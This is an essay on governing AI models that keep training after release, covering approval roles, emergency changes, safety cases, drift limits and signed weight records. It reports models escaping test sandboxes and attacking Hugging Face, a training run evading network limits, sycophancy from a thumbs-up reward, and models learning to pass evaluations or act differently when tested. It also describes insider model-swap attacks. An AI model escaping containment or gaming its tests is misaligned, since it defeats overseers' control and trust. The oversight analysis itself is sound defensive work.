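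Other evidence suggests that release dates still strongly influenced OpenAI's decisions. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees emailed executives with concerns that new models were poorly monitored during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October and complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replies that it keeps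 strengthening its safety practices.

OpenAI hopes to train Astra's base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. A refusal to sign off should therefore stay on record with the model. Whoever approves the next version needs the evidence behind the refusal and proof that further training removed the fault rather than just teaching the model to pass the test that exposed it.

### Who signs for each kind of change

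The table recommends approvers for five kinds of change. If an update fits more than one row, the stricter row should apply.

| Change | Preparer | Approver | Who may veto | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update inside approved limits | Training team | Automatic tests, under a written delegation from the release authority | Any evaluator or the engineer on call | Release authority, in a weekly summary; users, in a dated change log |
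| Change to the reward or data filters | Engineer on the training team | A colleague of the author and an evaluator, both required | Release authority | Data and security teams; the evaluators who run the monthly review |
| Change to the tests or limits | Evaluation team | Release authority and an evaluator who did not write the change | Head of security | Training team, without the test prompts; the board's safety committee if a limit becomes looser |
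| Update that may add a dangerous capability | Training team, with a report from the evaluators | Release authority and head of safety, both required | Chief scientist; the board's safety committee | Outside assessors; regulators where the law requires it |
| Emergency fix | Engineer on call | The same engineer, to restore an approved version; a second person from another team, for anything new | Release authority, at once or at the later review | Training and evaluation teams at once; users if behaviour changes |

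Adding the thumbs-up reward would have put the GPT-4o update in the second row. An evaluator would then have had to approve the reward before training, and could have asked which test would detect a model that had learned to please people. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on this feedback before, since it had collected the data for a couple of years. The rule therefore has to cover new uses of old data, because one that covered only new kinds of data would have missed this change.

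In the third row, the training team may comment on a test but has no veto, because it has a reason to reject a test that its model might fail. Evaluators should be able to tighten a limit immediately and seek approval afterwards, but loosening a limit should require the full procedure, particularly while a candidate that would benefit is waiting for release.

OpenAI expected the effects of the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. A dated entry in a change log takes little work and would let a customer who notices something odd connect it with an update.

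### When two people have to approve

Dual authorisation requires two people to approve exactly the same change. Neither should be its author, and they should come from different teams. If someone edits the change after the first approval, both have to review it again.

The benefit depends on whether the two think separately. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of fault 20 per cent of the time. If they work independently, both will miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the figure stays at 20 per cent. If the second copies the first half the time, it is

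0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 12 per cent

Each reviewer should therefore record a verdict before seeing the other's. They can discuss their verdicts afterwards, but the originals should stay in the record.

Requiring more signatures also blocks more good updates. If three people each hold a veto and each independently refuses 5 per cent of harmless updates by mistake, together they will refuse 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. A company can tolerate that for a few important decisions a year but not for several updates a day. Dual authorisation therefore suits changes to rewards, tests and limits, releases that may be dangerous, and any decision to overrule a failed test.

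OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists separation of duties among the access rules for models with a High level of dangerous capability. It also calls for more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the reward code counts as critical infrastructure. It should when a model keeps training after deployment, because an edit to that code can change the model for every user.

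### Letting a test sign

A release authority that lets an automatic test approve routine updates should set out this delegation in a short document. The document should state which kinds of update are covered, the exact version of the tests, the pass marks, the expiry date and who can withdraw the delegation. An update outside those terms is not approved, even if it passes the tests.

People still have to answer for the test's errors. The evaluation team should answer for any bug in the test program that lets a bad candidate through. If the program worked as designed but had no test for the fault, as with the missing sycophancy test, the release authority should answer, because it accepted the tests as sufficient. The training team should answer if it concealed a change that would have put the update outside the delegation. In each case, those responsible should have to explain the error,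 correct it and recheck earlier updates that passed the same way.

Before it signs, the release authority should also estimate how many faulty updates will be released. Suppose 5 per cent of updates contain a serious fault and the tests catch 95 per cent of those. A loop that produced 1,750 updates a year would make about 88 faulty ones, and four or five of them would pass the tests. If that is too many, the release authority needs better tests or fewer updates.

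Stopping an update should be easier than releasing one. One expert tester with a vague worry could be allowed to hold an update for 24 hours, after which the release authority would have to answer the worry in writing. At OpenAI in April 2025, this would have delayed the release by a day and required a named person to explain why the A/B test outweighed the experts' concerns. People usually fear that a committee with such powers will block a product by never deciding. To prevent this, OpenAI's framework says that its internal safety committee cannot "filibuster", but a hold that expires would also avoid the problem.

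### Emergency changes

OpenAI made two emergency changes to GPT-4o that carried different risks. One restored an earlier version that had already passed review and been in use for weeks. The other added a newly written system prompt, which reached users late on a Sunday night. An on-call engineer should be able to restore an approved version alone. New text or new weights should need a second person's approval, and the company can keep that person on call so that urgent fixes don't have to wait until morning.

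On the next working day, somebody who neither made nor approved the fix should examine what changed, whether the emergency was real and whether the fix had side effects. The fix should expire after perhaps three days unless it passes through the ordinary process. When it expires, the system should return to the last approved version, because undoing only the fix would bring back the original fault. Without an expiry date, a team late for a launch has a reason to call its update an emergency. The release authority could check for this with a monthly count of emergency changes by team.

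Nobody should need a second approval to stop training. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a time limit for responding to alerts that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September, a model in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The reason for the delay is not public, but the case appears to show the weakness of a deadline that depends on people to act. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

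### What the companies' own rules require

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, still refers readers to it for the approval rules.

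*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, reports that under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The words "such as" let the company choose which body decides. According to the same comparison, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sent high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

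METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the rules of all three companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It says the companies usually plan evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. That schedule could cover an update loop, but only if the companies treat each small update as something to evaluate.

OpenAI has the most detailed rules on when an updated model counts as new. Its Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, and an existing model if a major change in how people can use it makes the earlier safety reports out of date. The framework covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI can't know whether an update does that without testing it, so the rule works only if every candidate model gets at least a quick capability test. To catch small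 increases that add up, the test should compare each candidate with the last model that had a full safety report.

The framework is also narrow, covering only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI published it ten days before completing the GPT-4o rollout, but nothing in it would have stopped the release of a flattering chatbot. It would apply mainly to the fourth row of the table, which is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

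For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, the Frontier Governance Framework adds a rule that OpenAI will update its safety report on a model if further post-training materially changes what the model can do. OpenAI will also check every six months whether its most capable models need a new report. A training loop that produces a new version every five hours would produce almost 900 versions between checks. OpenAI may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, and a company that releases a slightly better model every few hours could use that exception indefinitely. The framework also allows OpenAI to run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but doesn't require them.

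### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the practice to both developing and deploying a model, and counts fine-tuning as development.

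On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposal's approval procedure. After the training team completes its safety case, another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and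 OpenAI will take this into account in performance reviews. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI will start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report is the most useful part for an update loop because someone is assigned to find fault. In April 2025, the expert testers had to raise doubts about a launch that everyone else seemed to want. A dissenter who works for the training team's manager may soften the criticism, so an evaluator from outside the team would be a better choice.

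The proposal fits a live update loop less well. It covers reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and a model that learns from its users is in training and deployed at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has the same problem. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to the public. A model already in public use has no further stage to enter, so its updates might never trigger a review. OpenAI also now thinks that frontier models should train without live internet access, which would be hard to reconcile with learning directly from work on customers' machines.

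A developer could instead write one safety case for the whole loop and treat it like process approval. The case would lapse if, for example, the reward code changed or drift passed its limit. The loop would then stop until the reviewers accepted a revised case.

### Whether people would approve by habit

The objection that approvers will stop reading closely is right for routine updates. A human signature could even do harm, because the evaluators might be less careful if they know a person is checking, while that person relies on their tests. In the table, software therefore approves these updates, and a named person is responsible for the delegation.

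For the less frequent decisions, a company can test its approvers with planted faults, as it can test its automatic gates. Staff outside the approval chain could submit changes with hidden flaws, such as a faulty new reward, and count how many the approvers catch. An approver who missed 30 per cent of such faults would have a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, chance of catching ten in a row. Ten catches in a row would therefore be good evidence that the approver misses fewer than 30 per cent, at least for faults like the planted ones. The planted changes must never reach users, and they must vary so that approvers don't learn to recognise the exercise.

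The GPT-4o case also shows that a slower pace would not be enough. OpenAI released five major updates in about a year, so it made such a decision roughly every ten weeks. The people involved knew that the experts were uneasy and discussed whether to hold the launch, so they weren't approving it by habit. They ​gave too much weight to the evidence that favoured the launch.

### Whether an approver inside the company is independent

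An approver whose pay and promotion depend on the head of the product may hesitate to stop the product. OpenAI's rules partly support this objection. Its leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. When OpenAI reorganised its safety work in 2025, a spokesperson said that rotating the leadership would bring "fresh and timely perspectives", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation does help against habit, but a member who wants another term has a reason not to annoy the people who grant it. The rules also don't prevent the chief executive from designating the head of a product to make the final decision.

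The main argument for letting insiders sign off is that they know the system, can see the data and can act within hours, while an outside body might take weeks. The Astra decision shows that insiders sometimes refuse to approve a release, but nobody outside can tell whether the safety staff could have stopped the model if the chief executive had wanted to release it. The emails that Frenkel and colleagues describe suggest that staff who objected earlier in the year could not prevail.

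On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can report that OpenAI declined to do so. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

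These assessors can examine and publish, but their published terms give them no power to stop a release. That may be enough for most updates, provided the internal release authority reports to someone outside the product organisation and no one can remove its head or cut their pay without the consent of the board's safety committee. If an update may add a dangerous capability, the committee should have to consent before release, because a board that can only reverse decisions may act after users have the model. The committee would need its own technical staff to use that power well. Otherwise it would depend on summaries from the managers it is supposed to check.

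## Approving models whose weights change without checkpoints

An approver can refuse an update only if there is a finished update to examine. Even Composer's five-hour cycle produces one. In some research systems, the weights change while the model is answering a request, or separately for each user, so there is no finished update to review before the change takes effect. Researchers have shown these methods mostly on small models. The methods differ in how much of the model changes and how long the change lasts, and these differences largely determine what an approver can still control.

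### Three ways to change weights in use

Test-time training means training a model further on the text in front of it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have the model work through a long document in blocks of about 1,000 tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the software measures the error, or loss, against the token that actually follows. After each block, the software moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss:

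new weights = old weights − η × ∇(average loss)

The number η sets the size of the step. A document of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates before the model begins its answer. If the answer is long enough to fill a block, the software trains the model on the answer too. The model starts the next document from the original weights.

To run faster, this model keeps a compressed version of the document in its weights, whereas a standard model looks back over the whole document for every new token. This made it 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. The models had 3 billion weights. More recently, *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tested models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

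*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single hard problem while the model is trying to solve it. The weights are needed only to find one good solution, such as a faster program, so an approver could check the program and have the developer delete the weights.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which the weight changes persist. The model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, called a self-edit. Software fine-tunes the model on that list, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that lead to the best scores, so the model gets better at writing its own training material.

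A model with 7 billion weights answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0 per cent with SEAL. The SEAL result was slightly better than the result of training on material written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

A developer can also train a small adapter for each user. If W₀ is a fixed matrix of weights and x is its input, a LoRA adapter adds a second term to the output:

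h = W₀x + BAx

LoRA changes only two thin matrices, B and A. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) notes that training a separate adapter for every user limits how far the method can scale. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares private adapters, each containing 4.19 million numbers, with the paper's own design, LINEUP, which trains eight numbers per user. All users share a bank of 32 adjustments, fixed in advance, and a user's history and current request determine which four the model applies. LINEUP scored best on all 12 measures, although most of the tasks involved only about 100 users and the underlying model was Llama-2-7B, which dates from 2023.

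Adapters are already in commercial use, mostly to specialise a model for a subject or task. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that serving systems typically hold thousands of them. Each adapter is still a file that somebody could test, so the difficulty with adapters is how many there are.

### What the approver loses

An evaluation of the original weights is out of date after the first update. Testing more often helps only if the model doesn't learn from the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them, or to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation resembles a test. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards.

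To know before release how a model will behave after months of use, developers would have to reproduce that use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on continual learning for language-model agents, argues that they probably can't. They could fill a memory with invented records, but imitating the long chains of cause and effect that build up in real work is much harder.

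The post also describes how developers lose a "last-mover advantage". With a frozen model, the developer can make safety training the last thing that changes the weights. When the weights change during use, training on users' data comes after safety training, and ordinary learning can weaken the model's refusals, as in the CodeBot example.

It is unclear how quickly training on harmless data makes a model unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which unsafe answers rose sharply after as few as 100 harmless training examples. In *When Safety Becomes an Outlier* (2026), small amounts of harmless data did little damage. Harmful answers rose fastest at intermediate amounts and levelled off by 10,000 examples. The model in that experiment had first been trained on 1,000 dangerous requests paired with safe replies, which may have made it more resistant to damage.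 An approver therefore can't assume that the first few hundred interactions are safe, or use a slow start to predict later damage.

Removing dangerous material from the original training data also becomes less useful, because the model may learn that material after deployment. A company that offers fine-tuning can scan a customer's whole dataset at once, but a malicious user of a model that keeps learning could supply the same material one harmless-looking piece at a time.

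### How values might shift in use

The post describes three ways a model's values, not only its skills, could change after release. Most of this is conjecture, but some observed behaviour supports each one.

The simplest way for a model to drift is for the job to become its training objective. Developers can remove practice tasks that reward bad behaviour, but a model that keeps training on the job learns from whatever the job rewards. The post compares this to people paid by the hour becoming less honest about how they spend their time. Researchers have observed that the effects of narrow training can spread to unrelated behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. One group trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding signs that an AI had written it. Nobody has shown a commercial product drifting this way.

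In value systematisation, which is more speculative, an agent comes to treat its separate values as special cases of one simpler value, much as a utilitarian reduces many moral intuitions to maximising welfare. A model facing a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness might conclude that one always outranks the other. A model without memory loses that conclusion when the chat ends, but one that keeps learning could carry it into later work. The result could be an improvement. The post cites no case of value systematisation in a deployed model, and it acknowledges that several researchers disagree about whether reflecting on goals would trigger it.

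Values might also spread between copies of a model. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the persona elsewhere, and groups of coding agents already share a file of instructions. Copies that share a memory or weight updates might pass on values directly, without relying on people to spread them.

The first possibility matters most for an approver now, because it requires only a badly chosen reward, not reflection or ambition by the model. The third possibility affects where to put an approval gate. If copies share what they learn, someone has to approve what enters the shared store, since one bad entry could reach every copy.

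### What an approver could sign instead

Without a candidate, an approver can still sign the limits within which a model may change. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Remedy | What the approver signs | When the approval lapses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift limit | A measure, a limit and a set of test requests | A copy reaches the limit | Misses changes that the requests don't reveal |
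| Fixed core with a small changeable part | The core, and the range of the changeable part | The core or the range changes | A small part can change behaviour a lot |
| Approved learning rule | The update code, its settings and its data sources | Any of these changes | Different data produce different models |
| Repeated corrective training | The corrective data, the interval and the test that follows | A session fails or doesn't take place | The model can drift between sessions |
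| Changing text, frozen weights | Each edit, or the test that admits edits | The underlying model changes | Some skills can't be taught through text |

The Oxford group proposes the drift limit, with automatic re-evaluation when a model crosses it, but says that none of its proposals is fully developed. Certified limits on single updates soon add up to a total too loose to be useful, so software should compare each copy directly with the evaluated original. A single user supplies little traffic for this comparison. Usama and Qadir's leakage test needs at least 451 requests at a 2 per cent limit, which would take more than three weeks for someone who sends 20 a day. The developer could instead send 451 standard requests to every copy. For a million copies, that would slightly exceed Tab's daily traffic, and the results would describe average requests rather than the user's own.

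The easiest drift limit to enforce is a reset of the weights, as in Tandon and colleagues' method. With that reset, a malicious document can affect only the answers about that document.

Several research designs already have a fixed core. Tandon and colleagues update only one kind of layer, in the last quarter of the model, and place an unchanging layer beside each one to protect what the model learned earlier. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, change only the last matrix in such layers, which lets them add the method to existing models. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest strategies and keeps the larger model that writes the solutions fixed. Saving computation is a common reason for these choices. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one training step on all the weights over a text of 100,000 tokens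 takes as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens.

The designers fixed part of the model to save computing or preserve knowledge, so an approver would need separate evidence that the fixed part preserves refusals. The MIT experiment with GPT-6 Astra showed that the small size of the changeable part isn't enough evidence. LINEUP is easier to examine because only eight numbers differ between users. If evaluators tried five values for each number, there would be 390,625 (5⁸) combinations. Software could test a large sample of them and refuse any user's numbers outside the tested range.

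Process approval can extend to a loop that has no promotion step if the approver signs off on the learning rule. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could be any program. In practice, both that study and SEAL let the model choose only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. An approver can read and sign that procedure. The approval could also require a data filter. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the training examples with the largest gradients do the most damage to safety. Leaving them out preserved much more of the safety training, and task performance stayed competitive.

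The learning rule needs its own separation of duties. In SEAL, the same model writes the training material and learns from it, although Zweiger and colleagues note that a separate teacher model could write the material. They also suggest that a model could write its own test questions where no others exist, but then the same model would both prepare a change and set the test for it.

Repeated corrective training would partly restore the developer's role as the last to change a model before deployment. The post describes a hypothetical in which a model receives a small amount of character training, which reinforces its intended values, every day before redeployment. This would create a daily checkpoint where a gate could be placed. There is little evidence for this proposal, and the earlier work on conditional misalignment suggests that corrective training can hide a fault instead of removing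 it. Training separate copies would also take a lot of compute. Zweiger and colleagues needed 30 to 45 seconds to train and test a model on one self-edit. If a corrective session took as long, a million daily sessions would keep about 350 to 520 machines like theirs running round the clock.

### Changing the text while the weights stay frozen

The last remedy in the table avoids the problem by storing what the system learns as readable text. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested this in a simulation of a lender's compliance checks, which flag some customers for review. The software could edit what Akhtyamov calls the harness (its instructions, its rules for using tools and the set of checks it ran) but not the model's weights.

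In the simulation, a regulator reinterprets a rule, so the old checks flag too many customers. The software proposes edits, and a gate tests each one on past cases relabelled under the new interpretation. If an edit corrects b errors and introduces c new ones among n relevant cases, its gain is (b − c)/n. The gate admits the edit only if the gain is statistically significant and the edit turns no more than 0.5 per cent of previously correct answers into errors.

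One rejected edit would have stopped the model from treating an official designation, such as a sanctions listing, as a reason to flag someone. Among 4,561 cases, it corrected 287 false alarms and introduced four new ones, a gain of 6.2 percentage points. But it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9 per cent) wrong, mostly by clearing people the lender should have flagged.

Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the admitted edits increased errors on past cases the gate had not seen. When Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check for fewer visible errors, the software admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. In 49 runs, the software ended up missing more than 10 per cent of the customers it should have flagged. The simulated staff reviewed every flag but only 5 per cent of cleared customers, so flagging fewer people was the easiest way to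 reduce visible errors.

Before deploying any change, the software writes a record that contains the hash of the previous record. If someone later removes or reorders records, the hashes no longer match. All 540 logs from the experiments, with 43,814 records, passed this check. This is good evidence that the logs were intact, but not that the decisions in them were right. Someone who controlled the whole log could rebuild it from the beginning, so a person outside the team should keep a copy of the latest hash. The simulation included no human approver, and each record lists the gate as the deployer.

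Akhtyamov admits that the method can't control a model that another company hosts. Fixing the weights "binds our changes and not the provider's", so the provider could still change a lender's model without notice, even if the lender's log is perfect. Akhtyamov recommends using a named model version and regularly sending it a fixed set of prompts to detect changes. A developer that runs its own model avoids this problem if it controls who can replace the weights.

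The experiment didn't use a language model, which weakens its results as evidence about them. A fixed rule made the decisions, and a random search proposed edits from a list that included the right answer. The gate also rejected the correct repair in half the runs of the hardest case, until Akhtyamov doubled the tolerance for spoiled answers to 1 per cent. A language model that wrote its own edits could propose changes that such a gate wasn't designed to check. Readable files are also easier to copy than weights, so they would be the easier route for a persona that tries to spread, according to the post.

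### What a sample of a million adapters can show

Suppose a company has a million users with one adapter each. If a reviewer needed two hours per adapter, examining all of them once would take more than 1,100 reviewers a year, and many of the adapters would change in the meantime. So the company examines a random sample of 1,000.

If a share p of the adapters is bad, and the reviewers recognise every bad one they see, the chance that the sample contains none is

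(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

| Bad adapters in the million | p | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.004% |

A clean sample is therefore good evidence against a widespread fault, such as a bad shared component that affects one user in a hundred. It lets the company say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 3,000 adapters are bad. But it is almost useless for detecting an insider who has tampered with the adapters of ten chosen people. The company would have to examine about 259,000 adapters to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those ten.

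If one bad adapter turned up in the sample, the total number of bad adapters could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 5,600, so the company should look for a common cause before treating the case as isolated.

The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If reviewers recognise a bad adapter only 17 per cent of the time, the best rate in Lamerton and Roger's audits, p in the formula becomes 0.17p. A clean sample would then be compatible with about 17,600 bad adapters.

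*MinT* (2026) describes a real catalogue of this size, in which a system built a million adapters and audited 256 of them. All 256 passed, which supports a claim about storing and finding adapters but not about how the adapted models behave. Even if all 256 had also passed a test of behaviour, about 11,600 of the million adapters could still have been bad.

The company would do better to run a short automatic test on every adapter and have people review the sample. *MinT* can already withhold a new adapter from users until the servers have loaded it, and a safety test could run during that wait. Reviewers should also choose some adapters deliberately, such as those that changed most since the last review or belong to people an attacker might target. They should report the results for these separately, because the calculation applies only to adapters chosen at random.

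### Whether to forbid unbounded updates

The post defines unbounded updates as those that can carry a model arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. It expresses the hope that companies won't release models with such updates to the public, especially if the updates are also unreadable. The case for banning these releases is that an approval can't remain meaningful without a known limit on how far the model may change.

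A ban would sacrifice some usefulness, since people want an assistant that stops repeating mistakes they have corrected. The size of the loss depends on how well text in the prompt can replace changes to the weights. On one of Sui and colleagues' classification tasks, a model without personalisation was right 47.0 per cent of the time. Adding the user's past records to the prompt raised this to 55.2 per cent, and a private adapter raised it to 61.9. On another task, the records did slightly better than private adapters, at 81.7 per cent against 80.1. Newer models probably make better use of long prompts, which would narrow the gap on the first task.

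The loss could be greater in research. The post quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that a model could not invent one new field after another without changing its weights, because a prompt can't hold that much unfamiliar knowledge. Byrnes doubts that language models could do it even if their weights changed. The post expects companies to keep unbounded models mostly for internal work and trusted partners, and to release frequent, fully evaluated snapshots to everyone else. Competition could upset this arrangement if somebody published an open model that learned without limits and worked much better.

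For now, a ban on unbounded updates in public products seems justified despite its drawbacks. It would still allow test-time training that resets after each document and adapters that stay within a tested range. It would rule out an endless series of self-edits like SEAL's. The ban should lapse only for a particular use where a developer can show that bounded methods fail and that evaluators can keep up with the changes.

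A review prompted by public release would not cover models that companies keep for themselves. Employees might rely on an unbounded internal model to write code or train its successor. The release authority should therefore require its approval for internal access too, and set a date on which the model stops learning until evaluators have tested it again.

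## Tying the approval to the weights users reach, and undoing a bad update

An approval protects users only if they get the weights that the approver accepted. An insider who can write to the servers could bypass every filter and test by loading a separately trained model in place of the approved one, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack. To prevent this, the developer needs a record of exactly which weights the release authority approved, and servers that load only those weights.

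### What a release record contains

The table sets out a possible record for one candidate, adapted from the way software companies document their releases.

| Entry | Contents | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Hash of the checkpoint from which training started | Training platform |
| Data | Hash of the batch, and the checkpoint that produced each interaction | Data pipeline |
| Reward, filters, settings | Version of each, and who approved its last change | Code repository |
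| Training code | Version, random seeds, software and hardware | Training platform |
| Candidate | Hash of the exact file that the servers will load | Training platform; evaluators recompute it |
| Test results | Scores, version of the tests, and the model's individual answers | Evaluation system |
| Approval | Named approver, or the delegation that lets a test approve | Release authority |
| Signature | Proof that nobody has altered the entries above | Signing service |

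The training platform should start the record when a cycle begins, because people make mistakes when they reconstruct it afterwards. The parent's hash links each record to the one before, so an investigator can trace any checkpoint back to the last baseline. When training ends, the platform hashes the candidate. Evaluators recompute the hash from the file they receive, test that file and add the results to the record. The release authority or an authorised test then adds the approval, and the signing service signs the whole record. Before a server loads any weights, its software checks the signature, hashes the file and compares that hash with the one in the record. If either check fails, the server keeps running the last approved version.

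The hash has to come from the file that will serve users. Engineers often quantise a model before deployment, storing each weight with less precision to save memory. This produces a different file and can change the model's behaviour, so Ghifiardi and Rachman plan to evaluate each model again after it is quantised.

Serving software can also change the weights by accident. While Ghifiardi and Rachman were comparing models, Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, automatically converted two of them to new weight files. The first answers came from the old files and the rest from the new ones. The researchers had recorded the files' hashes only at the start, so their original report listed the wrong hashes. They now plan to record the hash with every response and exclude any run in which it changes. A developer who recorded the hash with every response in production would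 know which checkpoint produced each response to a customer.

Approved weights can still give bad answers if something else on the server goes wrong. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that sent up to 16 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong place or corrupted the output. The system prompt, safeguards and routing rules therefore need signed records of their own.

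### Who should hold the signing key

Signing software uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. If the training team held the private key, it could sign a model that nobody had tested, and the servers would load it.

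No individual needs to hold the signing key. The e-commerce company Shopify built a service called Voucher to sign its packaged software. Each build pipeline calls Voucher, which runs security checks on the package and signs it according to the results, so teams outside security don't have to manage keys.

A similar service could sign weights. The security team would run it and keep the private key in a device that can sign but can't reveal the key. The release authority would set the conditions for a signature. For a routine update, the service would check that the test results fall within the limits of the delegation. For a new baseline, it would also wait for two named people to approve. Any change to these conditions should need approval from both the security team and the release authority, because someone who could change them alone would in effect control the key. Replacing the public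 key on the servers should need the same two approvals, since an insider who replaced it alone could make the servers accept a different signer.

### How Google blocks unapproved software

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a working system of this kind for ordinary software. Borg starts and manages programs in Google's data centres. An engineer other than the author normally has to approve each code change. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate listing the sources, the settings and the hash of the result. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Borg checks it against a policy that the service's owners wrote. Changes to that policy also need review. The check applies even to employees who have permission to deploy.

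A program that passes receives a credential that proves its identity to Google's other services, while one that fails doesn't start and so can't reach user data. An AI developer could similarly require servers to prove that they have loaded approved weights before giving them the credential they need to receive customer requests. If an insider started a private server with other weights, it would then receive no customer requests.

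Google's approach would need two changes to work for an update loop. Its policy covers programs and their settings, but a model server may load its weights from separate storage, so the policy would have to cover the weights file as well. Google also rechecks running programs at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply. These checks would need to run more often, because on a five-hour cycle a checkpoint could be deployed and replaced between two daily checks.

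Google says that human review before deployment doesn't suit the "iterative development of machine learning code", and that it uses alternative controls there, but it doesn't describe them. Google's account is a good guide to refusing unapproved files, though it doesn't explain how to approve a model that changes every few hours.

Google still uses Binary Authorization to verify where its code came from, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025), both at Google Cloud. The payments company Block added a similar check because its servers would otherwise run a package even if someone had swapped it after review.

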